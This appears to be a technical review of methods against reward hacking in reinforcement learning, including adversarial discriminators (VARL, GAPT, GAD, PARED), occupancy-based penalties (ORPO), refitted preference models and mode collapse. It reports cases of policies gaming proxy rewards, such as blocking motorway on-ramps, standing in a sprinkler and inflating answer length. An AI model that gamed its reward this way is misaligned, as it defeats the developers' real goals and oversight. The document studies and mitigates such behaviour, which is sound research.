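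The table shows results on melodies from the test set and from a collection the system never trained on. Harmony is the proportion of the time that the melody note belongs to the chord, and variety estimates the number of distinct chord patterns. ReaLchords is an earlier system that uses reinforcement learning without this discriminator.

| System | Harmony, test set | Variety, test set | Harmony, new collection | Variety, new collection |
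|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.37 | 29.5 | 0.36 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords | 0.48 | 21.0 | 0.48 | 8.4 |
| GAPT without the discriminator | 0.48 | 20.8 | 0.45 | 8.0 |
| GAPT | 0.50 | 26.6 | 0.47 | 11.3 |
| Original songs | 0.73 | 27.9 | 0.78 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost variety without reducing harmony, and it had a similar effect with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. Wu and colleagues also tested the systems with a second model that improvised melodies. GAPT again did much better than the same system without the discriminator, but the pretrained model matched its harmony and had more variety. They attribute this to the improvising model, which had learned to adapt to the accompanying chords.

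Twelve experienced musicians then played with the pretrained model, ReaLchords and GAPT, without knowing which was which. They played a fixed melody, changed key halfway through an improvisation, and improvised together with the system. On average, they rated GAPT highest for how well the harmony matched, how quickly it adapted and how much they felt in control. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed and control. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

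The musicians' ratings are weaker evidence for the discriminator than the simulations are. The musicians didn't play with the version of GAPT that lacked only the discriminator. ReaLchords also differed from GAPT in its training songs and in having no bonus for randomness, which could explain some of the difference in ratings.

The policy still needed other rewards besides the discriminator. When Wu and colleagues removed the written penalties, the policy produced invalid chord sequences. Real songs contain no such sequences, so a fully trained discriminator should have penalized them heavily. This one was rarely updated and evidently didn't penalize them enough. Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony from 0.50 to 0.46 and didn't increase variety.

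### A guarantee against making things worse

The evidence for VARL and GAPT is experimental. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a theorem for a slightly different arrangement, in which the discriminator compares the policy with its anchor instead of with demonstrations. The anchor may itself imitate people, as in their traffic simulation, where it is based on a standard model of human driving.

The case starts from a definition of a reasonable proxy, a reward that stands in for an unknown true reward. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that the anchor produces. Reward hacking then means that a policy trained on the proxy gets a lower true reward than the anchor does. In the traffic simulation, the true goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But a policy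 trained on speed used its self-driving cars to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps never arrived.

Let r be the correlation, and measure each reward's gain over the anchor in standard deviations of that reward under the anchor's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain – √((1 – r²) × χ²))

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the average over the policy's behaviour of ρ_policy/ρ_anchor – 1, and ρ is the occupancy measure, the same quantity that GAIL matches. The guarantee applies to any policy that never does something the anchor never does. If the right-hand side is positive, the policy has improved on the anchor by the true measure, even though nobody can observe that measure.

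The earlier example shows how the guarantee works. The anchor matches the demonstrators, and the reward model wrongly gives C a score of 2, although the true scores of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0. The correlation between the reward model's scores and the true scores is about 0.49. The policy trained with a KL penalty and a β of 0.5 gave C 66% of the time. Its proxy gain is 1.62 and its χ² is 3.6, so the theorem guarantees only that the true reward fell by no more than 0.07 standard deviations. It fell by almost exactly that much, because B became slightly rarer. A more cautious policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.38, 0.41 and 0.21 has a proxy gain of 0.5 and a χ² of 0.25. The theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.13 for this policy, and the actual gain is 0.24.

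Developers can calculate the guarantee only if they know r, which depends on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that in some cases a better policy exists but the right-hand side can never be positive. In those cases, maximizing it would keep the policy from getting worse but wouldn't improve it.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend χ² over KL because it penalizes unusual behaviour more heavily. If the policy does something 100 times as often as the anchor, the log ratio that KL averages is 4.6, while the corresponding term in χ² is 99. They also recommend comparing occupancy measures rather than action choices in each state, because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the anchor's choices but took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that no penalty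 based only on action choices can give a guarantee like theirs in every environment. For a chatbot that gives single answers, the two comparisons are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this to change as language models hold longer conversations and use tools.

Nobody can compute occupancy measures directly in a large environment, so their method, ORPO (occupancy-regularized policy optimization), estimates the ratio with a discriminator. The discriminator's logit d estimates the logarithm of ρ_policy/ρ_anchor, and the reward for each step becomes

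proxy reward – (λ/√χ²) × exp(d)

where λ sets the strength of the limit. The table gives the median true reward in five environments, where higher is better. In the language model environment, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a small one was the proxy. The tomato task is a small grid world in which a robot can earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, from where all the plants appear watered.

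| Environment | Anchor | Proxy with no limit | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | –2.28 | –57.4 | –1.33 | –1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | –12.3 | –29.6 | –12.2 | –11.2 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | –72.6 | –599 | –73.4 | –47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 |

Without a limit, the policy did much worse than the anchor in every environment. The occupancy limit prevented this in all of them, and for glucose control it brought the policy close to one trained on the true reward, which scored –43.4. In the pandemic environment, a policy trained on the true reward scored –2.65, so the policy trained with the limit missed most of the possible improvement. For the language model, the two penalties gave nearly the same result, and ORPO's discriminator wasn't needed because the probabilities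 of whole answers are known.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found two problems with these experiments. Laidlaw and colleagues had chosen the best value of λ by looking at the true reward, which developers can't do in practice. The discriminator also received only a few updates per round, so its estimates were inaccurate and some policies still entered states that the anchor never visits. When Liu and colleagues trained the discriminator more thoroughly, those visits became much rarer. This conflicts with the advice from VARL and GAPT to hold the discriminator back, probably because ORPO needs an accurate estimate of a ratio, while the other two methods need a reward that the policy can still improve.

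Liu and colleagues also propose training the policy against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. Their lower bound on the true gain is tighter, and in the toy case it equals the actual change for both policies. Their policies did better than ORPO's under worst-case rewards and remained competitive on the true reward. But developers still have to choose r, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it.

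### What the combination costs

Training on both rewards with VARL requires a check and a moderate number of demonstrations for the same kind of task. Damani and colleagues leave the case of limited demonstrations to future work. VARL also requires a second network about as large as the policy. For stories, another language model has to describe every sample before the discriminator can score it.

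Adversarial training also requires more tuning. *AMP* describes adversarial reinforcement learning as highly unstable, and Damani and colleagues say they reduced the instability through engineering effort but didn't eliminate it. A developer who copies VARL has to choose a feature map, a warm-up period, an accuracy threshold and a way of storing old answers. GAPT adds reward weights and a different threshold. None of these papers shows that the same settings work across many tasks.

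VARL depends most on its demonstrations. It coped with a set in which one in ten contained cheating, but Damani and colleagues claim only that it can prevent reward hacking when the demonstrations contain desirable behaviour. If half of the demonstrations contained cheating, an up-to-date discriminator wouldn't treat cheating as a sign that a response came from the policy until the policy cheated more than half the time.

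Good demonstrations have a different problem, because an excellent method can be as rare in them as a cheat. If one demonstrator in a hundred uses such a method and the policy learns to use it every time, the best discriminator gives it a score of 0.01/(0.01 + 1), or about 0.01, and VARL reduces the policy's reward accordingly. If people usually fix bugs with small changes, the policy is penalized in the same way for rewriting code, even when a bug requires it. Developers can avoid some of this by leaving the method out of the discriminator's input, but then the discriminator no longer limits which methods the policy uses.

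## Whether a changing reward helps or harms

VARL needs a warm-up period, an accuracy threshold and a store of old answers because its reward changes while the policy trains. Researchers disagree about whether that change is a weakness. Chirra and colleagues, who work on simulated control, start from the common view that adversarial training is unstable because each model's target changes whenever the other improves. Ye and colleagues, who work on language models, think refitting the discriminator keeps its feedback stable and that frozen reward models are easier to exploit.

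A frozen reward is reliable only for behaviour like that in its training data. In the toy case, a discriminator frozen at the start keeps rewarding more A even after the policy matches the demonstrators. A frozen preference model goes stale because it learned its scores from the anchor's answers, and training moves the policy towards answers unlike any that the raters compared. Refitting the reward addresses both kinds of staleness, but it also makes the target change as the policy improves.

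### How refitting goes wrong

Suppose the discriminator learns much faster than the policy. One reliable difference, such as a phrase that demonstrators never use, is enough for it to separate the policy's answers from the demonstrators'. Once it has found such a difference, its loss is close to zero and further training changes it little, so its scores don't show which of the policy's answers are better than the others.

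The policy update can make this worse. Ye and colleagues use GRPO, an algorithm that generates eight answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If half of the answers have a reward of 0.001 and half have 0.002, the adjusted rewards are –1 and 1, the same as for rewards of 0.2 and 0.8. The policy is therefore updated as strongly as it would be for a large difference in reward, even though the small difference may be mostly noise.

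The two models can also chase each other. In the toy case, let each update multiply every answer's probability by the exponential of its logit and then rescale the results to add up to 1. For the best discriminator that exponential is μ/π, so an up-to-date discriminator brings the policy to a perfect match in one round. Now suppose that the discriminator runs one round late:

| Round | A | B | C | Policy output behind the reward |
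|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | – |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | round 0 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 | round 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 | round 1 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | round 2 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | round 3 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | round 4 |

The policy reaches the demonstrators' frequencies in rounds 1 and 4 but doesn't stay there, because the reward is still based on an earlier policy. The sequence repeats every six rounds. Smaller steps stop this cycle. With updates a quarter as large, the policy's error in the log-odds of A against C falls to 75%, 50% and then 31% of its original size, and keeps shrinking. The swings in story length that Damani and colleagues saw with a full-text discriminator look like the same kind of cycle.

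A third problem is that the discriminator can forget what it learned from the policy's earlier output. Suppose one demonstration in a hundred contains a trick that the policy used to overuse but has now stopped using. If the discriminator trains on the demonstrations and only the policy's latest output, the trick appears only in the demonstrations, so the optimal discriminator gives it a D of 1. The policy can then earn a high reward by using the trick again, until the next refit. If the demonstrations don't contain the trick either, the discriminator has no examples of it, and its reward depends on how the network happens to generalize.

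### Keeping the two models in balance

The largest test of these ideas on chat models used GAD (generative adversarial distillation), Ye and colleagues' method for training a student model on a teacher's text when the teacher's internal probabilities are unavailable. The teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, answered 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, and the students were five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. During a warm-up epoch (one pass through the data), each student was fine-tuned on the teacher's answers while the discriminator, a copy of the student with an extra output layer, learned to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's. Two epochs of adversarial training followed.

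GPT-4o graded each answer against one it had written itself. In the table, the first score in each pair is for held-out prompts from the same source, and the second is the average for three other prompt sets. The teacher scored 51.7 and 49.8.

| Student | Before training | Fine-tuning only | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.8 / 46.0 | 47.5 / 46.2 | 48.9 / 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.7 / 48.3 | 49.2 / 48.3 | 50.8 / 50.0 |
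| Qwen2.5, 14B | 50.0 / 49.5 | 50.6 / 49.1 | 52.1 / 51.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.0 / 46.6 | 47.6 / 47.4 | 48.1 / 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.9 / 47.6 | 49.7 / 48.4 | 50.3 / 49.5 |

GAD beat fine-tuning for every student, and by a wider margin on the unfamiliar prompts, where fine-tuning did little for the Qwen models. In almost all comparisons, human evaluators preferred GAD's answer more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time.

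However, the 14-billion-parameter student outscored its teacher, which is suspicious because a perfect imitator would only match it. The student's answers on the main test averaged 439 tokens, against 329 for the teacher and 322 for the student before training. If GPT-4o gives higher scores to longer answers, some of the gain comes from length rather than closer imitation.

When Ye and colleagues skipped the student's warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter student's main score fell from 50.8 to 49.7. When they skipped the discriminator's warm-up, it fell to 49.0, slightly below the score from fine-tuning alone. They think that an unprepared student is too easy to detect, while an unprepared discriminator gives uninformative feedback to a student that is already ahead of it. Pairing the 3-billion-parameter student with a larger, 7-billion-parameter discriminator also lowered its score, from 48.9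 to 47.8.

Xu and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots support the same conclusion. On eight control tasks, preparing the reward along with the policy made learning faster and steadier than preparing the policy alone, which left training unstable on two of the tasks. After the warm-up, VARL and GAPT continue to balance the models by skipping discriminator updates whenever the discriminator is too far ahead.

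Balancing the discriminator against the student isn't enough by itself, however. In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter student model to put objects on a plate with a robot arm. Their discriminator compared the student's behaviour with a fixed bank of recordings from a better policy. It seemed too strong in an early run, where it reached an accuracy of 0.998 within a few steps and the student's success rate stayed at about 25%. When they weakened it until its accuracy was between 0.7 and 0.8, the success rate still didn't change.

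A higher learning rate for the policy seems to have helped. With a similar discriminator and a learning rate of 0.00005, the student reached 69%, and 77% with more updates per batch. The runs differ in several settings, so Zhu and Wang don't claim that the learning rate was the cause. The main lesson is that slow policy learning can be mistaken for a problem caused by the moving reward.

### Memory and damping

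The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old policy outputs into the discriminator's training data. In the earlier example, the trick appears in one demonstration in a hundred. If half of the discriminator's policy examples are old outputs, and one in ten of those used the trick, then the trick appears in 5% of the policy examples. The best discriminator gives it a D of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.05), or 0.17, instead of 1.

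Replay also shifts where training settles. If half of the policy examples always came from the untrained policy, the toy policy would end up giving A 80% of the time, B 20% and C never, because the store already contains more C than the demonstrations do. A store that discards old outputs avoids this in the long run but forgets sooner. Zhu and Wang keep only the last four batches, while VARL samples from the whole history of passing answers. Nobody seems to have a principled rule for choosing between these approaches.

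Other remedies slow the policy's changes or limit the size of its rewards. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) refit a preference reward and penalise the policy for drifting from a moving average of its own past weights. Because this average follows the policy, the penalty limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can eventually go, whereas a fixed reference point would limit the total distance.

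Zhu and Wang use label smoothing, which trains the discriminator to output 0.9 for the teacher and 0.1 for the student instead of 1 and 0. The best discriminator's output then stays between 0.1 and 0.9, so the logit reward stays between –2.2 and 2.2 however much the teacher and student differ.

The shape of the reward matters for similar reasons. If x is the logit, the formula that Chirra and colleagues' search produced is

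reward = 0.5 × σ(x) × (tanh(x) + 1)

where σ is the logistic function and tanh rises from –1 to 1 as x increases. The reward lies between 0 and 1. It equals 0.25 when the policy and the expert do something equally often, and only 0.002 when x is –2, which Chirra and colleagues associate with nearly random behaviour. GAIL's original reward is 0.69 and 0.13 at those two points, so it pays nearly random behaviour almost a fifth of what it pays a match. They suggest that this adds noise to training. The new formula isn't a general cure: on three small arcade games it beat GAIL's reward under three of the five ways they tried of regularizing the discriminator, and lost under the other two.

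### When the game settles

Goodfellow and colleagues' proof doesn't cover alternating updates of two networks. Xu and colleagues prove something closer to a guarantee for their method of preparing both the policy and the reward. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average true reward that the trained policy loses relative to the expert is at most

C|S||A|H²/(KN) + √(|S||A|H²/N) + √(|S||A|H⁴/(KN))

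Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps in an episode, K is the number of training rounds and N is the number of demonstrations. C is the largest factor by which the copied policy visits any state more often than the expert does.

The first and last terms shrink as training continues. The middle term doesn't depend on K, so refitting can't remove the error from having too few demonstrations. Halving that error takes four times as many demonstrations. A poor starting reward adds a fixed error divided by K, so it does the most harm in short runs.

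The result covers only problems small enough to list every state and action in a table, with a reward that the algorithm solves for exactly in each round and policy steps that get smaller as the planned number of rounds grows. It also applies to a policy drawn at random from all the rounds, while most developers keep the last policy or the one that scored best on a test. The cycle in the toy case shows why this difference matters, although its steps are too large for the theorem. A random draw from the six rounds gives A, B and C with probabilities of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20, which is reasonably close to the demonstrators, but the policy at round 6 is back where training began.

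*C-GAIL* (2024) instead uses control theory, treating GAIL's training as a system that changes continuously over time and adding a controller that pushes it towards the matching state. The paper proves that the controlled system is stable at that state when the task has one step. In experiments, the controlled version reached expert scores faster and with less oscillation. But the proof doesn't cover the separate jumps of real updates, which cause the toy policy to overshoot.

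These results are at best encouraging background for language models. A chatbot has far too many possible answers to fit in a table, and the theorems don't cover two large networks that learn at different speeds.

### Freezing the discriminator

Ye and colleagues tested whether refitting the discriminator helps by training a student against a frozen one. They fine-tuned the student for one epoch, trained a discriminator on its output for two epochs, then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student began to write answers of up to 1,300 tokens, roughly four times the teacher's average and close to the limit of 1,536. They saw no sign of this over the whole run when the discriminator was refitted.

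The contrast is striking, but "stable" needs qualification. With the refitted discriminator, the largest student's answers also grew a third longer than the teacher's. For their main results, Ye and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers had an acceptable length, so the reported scores leave out any checkpoints that had drifted too far.

Wiliński and colleagues ran a more informative version of the test with their method, PARED. Its discriminator receives eight features of each answer: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the shares of five topics, and length. It is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their products, so anyone can read its weights. The demonstrations were 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1, half written for adults and half for children. Each audience had its own discriminator. The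 policy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, either in its original chat version or after fine-tuning on the demonstrations.

The refitted discriminator gives half its training weight to the initial data and half to outputs from the last 30 steps, with the matching demonstrations. When training started from the fine-tuned model, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens under the frozen discriminator and from 553 to 648 under the refitted one. The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens.

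The weights explain the difference. For adults, the frozen discriminator's terms for length and its square add about 2.4 to the logit as an answer grows from 532 to 1,480 tokens. This multiplies the estimated odds that the answer is a demonstration by about 11, before counting the terms that multiply length by other features. By the end of training, the frozen discriminator ranked a random demonstration above a random policy answer only 8% of the time. The refitted discriminator did so 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

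The next table shows how often a judge preferred each trained policy to the original chat model, excluding ties. Fine-tuning alone achieved 79.0%.

| Starting point | Features | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | all eight | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | all eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Chat model | without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Fine-tuned model | without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

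With all eight features, the frozen reward made the fine-tuned model much worse, and refitting improved it. Without the length feature, the gap between the frozen and refitted rewards nearly vanished. So refitting helped here mainly by closing one loophole, and removing the length feature closed it about as well. With refitting, though, developers don't have to find the loophole first. A frozen reward takes less computation and is easier to inspect, and the bottom two rows suggest it works well when its features leave little to exploit.

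Wiliński and colleagues report no instability from refitting. But they refit a logistic regression with a few dozen weights, which can't memorize the demonstrations as a large network might, and each refit has a single best solution. Their runs are therefore weak evidence on the instability that people fear in training large discriminators.

PARED reached 85.8%, compared with 82.0% for DPO trained from the fine-tuned model. DPO learned from pairs of demonstrations and stored policy answers, without refitting or the feature map, so this comparison does not test PARED against training on human preferences. On a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, PARED again scored higher than DPO, 61.8% to 54.2%, but training directly on the average of the two ratings reached 75.9%.

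All these win rates come from one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which compared each pair in both orders. The margins of error cover the choice of test prompts but not variation between training runs or the judge's preferences in style and length. Better imitation probably does not explain PARED's best result. When training started from the fine-tuned model, the overall distance between the policy's features and the demonstrations' roughly tripled, even as the policy did better in the judge's comparisons. The permanent weight on old outputs may contribute, since it moves the point where training settles away from an exact match.

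Both experiments also used only a weak KL penalty when training with the frozen reward. Ye and colleagues set β to 0.001 and Wiliński and colleagues set it to 0.01, far below the value of 1 at which a frozen authorship score ideally leads to an exact match. GRPO rescales the rewards, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a frozen discriminator with a much stronger penalty would have been a fairer baseline.

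### Refitting a preference reward

Developers of preference rewards ran into the same problem early. Christiano and colleagues trained an agent that played endless rallies in Pong because its reward model had learned only from comparisons collected at the start of training. Two recent projects run repeated rounds of RLHF on language models, using fresh comparisons from simulated raters.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and treated its score as the true reward. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward models had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the simulated rater chose between them. They then trained a new reward model on these choices and used it to train the policy.

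After a single round, the true score collapsed below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed above zero at those distances. This held even when each reward model learned only from the newest 1,000 comparisons, no more data than in the first round. Fresh comparisons therefore help even when they don't increase the amount of training data.

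Keeping all the old comparisons alongside the new ones worked best, probably because a comparison between two recent answers reveals little about a fault they share. If the policy now flatters the user in every answer, raters choose between two flattering answers, and their choice hardly depends on the flattery. Older pairs may still contain an answer that doesn't flatter. Averaging the weights or scores of successive reward models did no better than using the latest model alone, though averaging scores worked better with larger reward models.

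Refitting couldn't repair a policy that was already badly damaged. When Wolf and colleagues carried each round's policy into the next, its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the fine-tuned model in every round was the most reliable choice. Progress levelled off after about three rounds, and some exploitation of the reward model remained in every version.

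Asghari and colleagues refit the reward model far more often, updating it and the policy after every 64 comparisons. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the rater's choices. As a baseline, they collected all the comparisons from the initial policy and then trained against a frozen reward model. In another version, they retrained both the reward model and the policy from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons. Both ways of refitting did better than the frozen reward model.

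The best version needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the performance the frozen reward reached with 200,000. Refitting doesn't account for all of that tenfold reduction, because this version also estimated its uncertainty and selected the pairs with the most uncertain predictions for the rater to compare. The paper's predicted thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons is extrapolated from fitted curves. The same simulated rater made the choices used for training and those used to calculate the final win rates, so the experiment can't show whether people would have liked the results.

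Their work also shows that instability isn't limited to discriminators. With earlier methods for continuous RLHF, models improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but limited performance. Their update gives the preferred answer in a pair a positive signal and the other an equal negative one. They found that adding a small positive constant to both signals prevented the collapse. A plausible explanation is that lowering the probability of a bad answer doesn't control which other answers become more likely, and over many updates some of those are nonsense.

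### Refitting or the kind of reward

Most of the measured advantage of discriminators over conventional reward models seems to come from refitting. Frozen discriminators failed in much the same way as frozen preference models, and preference models became harder to exploit when researchers refitted them. Ye and colleagues compare an evolving discriminator with a fixed reward model, so both the type of reward and whether it is refitted differ. No experiment here tests both types of reward, each frozen and refitted, on the same policy, so we can't say how much each factor contributes.

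The kind of reward still affects what a refit can correct. A discriminator always compares the policy's output with demonstrations, so it can detect a fault that every recent answer shares, if the fault is visible in its input and rare among the demonstrations. A preference model refitted on pairs of recent answers can't reliably detect such a fault. Developers could make these faults easier for it to detect by asking raters to compare some of the policy's answers with demonstrations or with an older policy's answers.

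Preference models and discriminators also differ in how long developers have to keep refitting them. If raters' opinions stay the same, each new batch of comparisons should correct the preference model less than the one before, and developers can reasonably freeze it at some point. They have to keep refitting a discriminator until the policy matches the demonstrators.

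## Which method loses variety, and why

A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, a kind of output more common than those around it. Researchers use "mode collapse" for two different failures. In work on GANs, it means the generator misses some of the peaks in its training data. The objective rewards covering them, so a collapsed generator falls short of its target. The online essay *Generative AI mode collapse* applies the term by analogy to language models that lose variety after preference training, such as those that won't write unrhymed poems. For these models, the target itself may be narrow. In the toy case, a policy trained on accurate scores with a weak KL penalty gives the raters' favourite answer, B, more than 99.9% of the time, which is the correct solution to the problem its developers set.

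Smaller updates or a better discriminator should bring a discriminator-trained policy closer to the demonstrators' full variety. A preference-trained policy needs a different remedy, because better training moves it closer to the behaviour with the highest reward.

### Covering and seeking

When a policy can't match its target, the divergence that training minimizes determines what it gives up. Suppose that demonstrators answer a question either in one sentence or in a long essay, and rarely in between. The policy can learn only one typical length and how widely to vary around it. The table compares two such policies:

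| | Very short | Short | Medium | Long | Very long | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.45 | – | – |
| Narrow policy | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Broad policy | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 1.13 |

The forward KL averages over the demonstrations. Nearly half of them are very long, and the narrow policy almost never writes a very long answer, so the forward KL is lower for the broad policy. The reverse KL averages over the policy's own answers. The broad policy writes medium-length answers 15 times as often as the demonstrators do, so the reverse KL is lower for the narrow policy. Researchers therefore call the forward KL mode-covering and the reverse KL mode-seeking. *TMPO* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the policy never produces something that the target contains. The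 forward KL is then infinite, while the missing output adds nothing to the reverse KL.

The broad policy keeps both kinds of answer, but 70% of its answers have lengths that demonstrators choose only 10% of the time.

Ye and colleagues found the same contrast in a toy test of their adversarial method, GAD. The teacher's distribution over the numbers 0 to 9 had several peaks, while the student could represent only a single bell-shaped peak. A student that copied the teacher's samples spread its probability over all ten numbers. The adversarial student settled on peaks it could reach, because GAD's discriminator learns an estimate of the log density ratio, and maximizing that ratio minimizes the reverse KL. Ye and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the student avoids outputs the teacher rarely gives. But the result also shows that a discriminator-trained policy can lose variety when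 it is too simple to match its target.

A language model can represent many peaks. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that the labels "covering" and "seeking" apply only when a policy is too restricted to match its target. A policy with two peaks could match the demonstrators in the table, making both divergences zero. In an example from *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning with the usual reverse-KL penalty exactly recovers a two-peaked target if the reward is positive for outputs that the anchor gives too rarely and negative for those it gives too often. The reverse KL therefore doesn't cause collapse by itself. The shape of the target matters more, and in preference training the score largely determines that shape.

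### Why a perfect score can narrow a policy

GX-Chen and colleagues compare two answers under the optimal policy for a KL-penalized reward. The formula for that policy gives

ln(π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)) = ln(π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)) + (r(y₁) – r(y₂))/β

When β is 0.001, a value developers commonly use, a score difference of only 0.1 makes the higher-scoring of two answers more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, if the anchor gives both equally often. Raising β doesn't always increase variety. In the toy case, where the anchor gives A twice as often as B and B scores 1 point more, B is more likely until β reaches 1.44, where the two are equally likely. Raising β further makes A more likely than B.

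Equal scores cause a different problem because the optimal policy keeps the anchor's proportions. A good answer that the anchor rarely gives stays rare compared with an equally good common one. GX-Chen and colleagues demonstrated this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. With ordinary training, all but one run ended up producing a single number, in most cases 1, which the untrained model already favoured.

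The optimum would have kept the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so it doesn't fully explain the runs that ended on 2. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximizing average reward, and that the KL penalty only opposes it. A policy gets the same average reward whether it gives two equally good answers or just one of them. An answer that comes up more often in early batches also gets more reinforcement, which can turn a small lead into a large one. Preference-trained policies can therefore collapse in both senses.

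*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof shows only that the optimal policy gives every answer a probability above zero if the anchor does, and an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice. The dispute is mostly about the definition of collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether every high-scoring answer is likely, which is closer to what users would notice. The later abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is more cautious than the title and says that common settings tend to produce concentrated targets.

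### Raters who prefer typical text

The score may also favour whatever is already common. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, and that this typicality bias enters the reward model. They write the score as

r(y) = true quality + α ln π₀(y)

where α measures the strength of the bias. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct, and checked whether the raters found the more typical answer more helpful. Using two base models (models before any post-training) to measure typicality, they got values of 0.57 and 0.65, both clearly above zero.

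Substituting this score into the formula for the optimal policy raises the anchor's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose that A, B and C are equally good, and that the anchor matches the demonstrators by giving them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.5, the policy's probabilities are 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. With β = 0.1, it gives A 99% of the time. When answers are otherwise tied, as they often are in jokes and stories, the bias determines which one the policy favours.

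The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality per token, but the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so their α should be rescaled before it is used there. I didn't rescale it in this example. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. The more typical one may be clearer, and raters aren't wrong to reward clarity. More comparisons wouldn't remove the bias, though, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated preference reward can preserve it.

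### Variety before and after training

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) measured variety at each stage of RLHF. RLHF produced less varied answers than supervised fine-tuning, both to the same prompt and across different prompts.

More recent measurements put much of the loss earlier. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released it at every stage of training. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they generated 16 answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's variety:

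| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | –62 | –4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | –38 | –23 | –5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | –7 | 93% |

Fine-tuning on demonstrations caused the largest loss of variety in both full versions, although it minimizes a divergence that penalizes a model for missing any of the demonstrated answers. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data. The Think version learned from reasoning written by only two teacher models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model, but its demonstrations came from more sources, and it typically recovered about 40% of the lost variety. A discriminator trained on the two teachers' answers would have the same narrow target, so matching a distribution preserves only the variety that the demonstrations contain.

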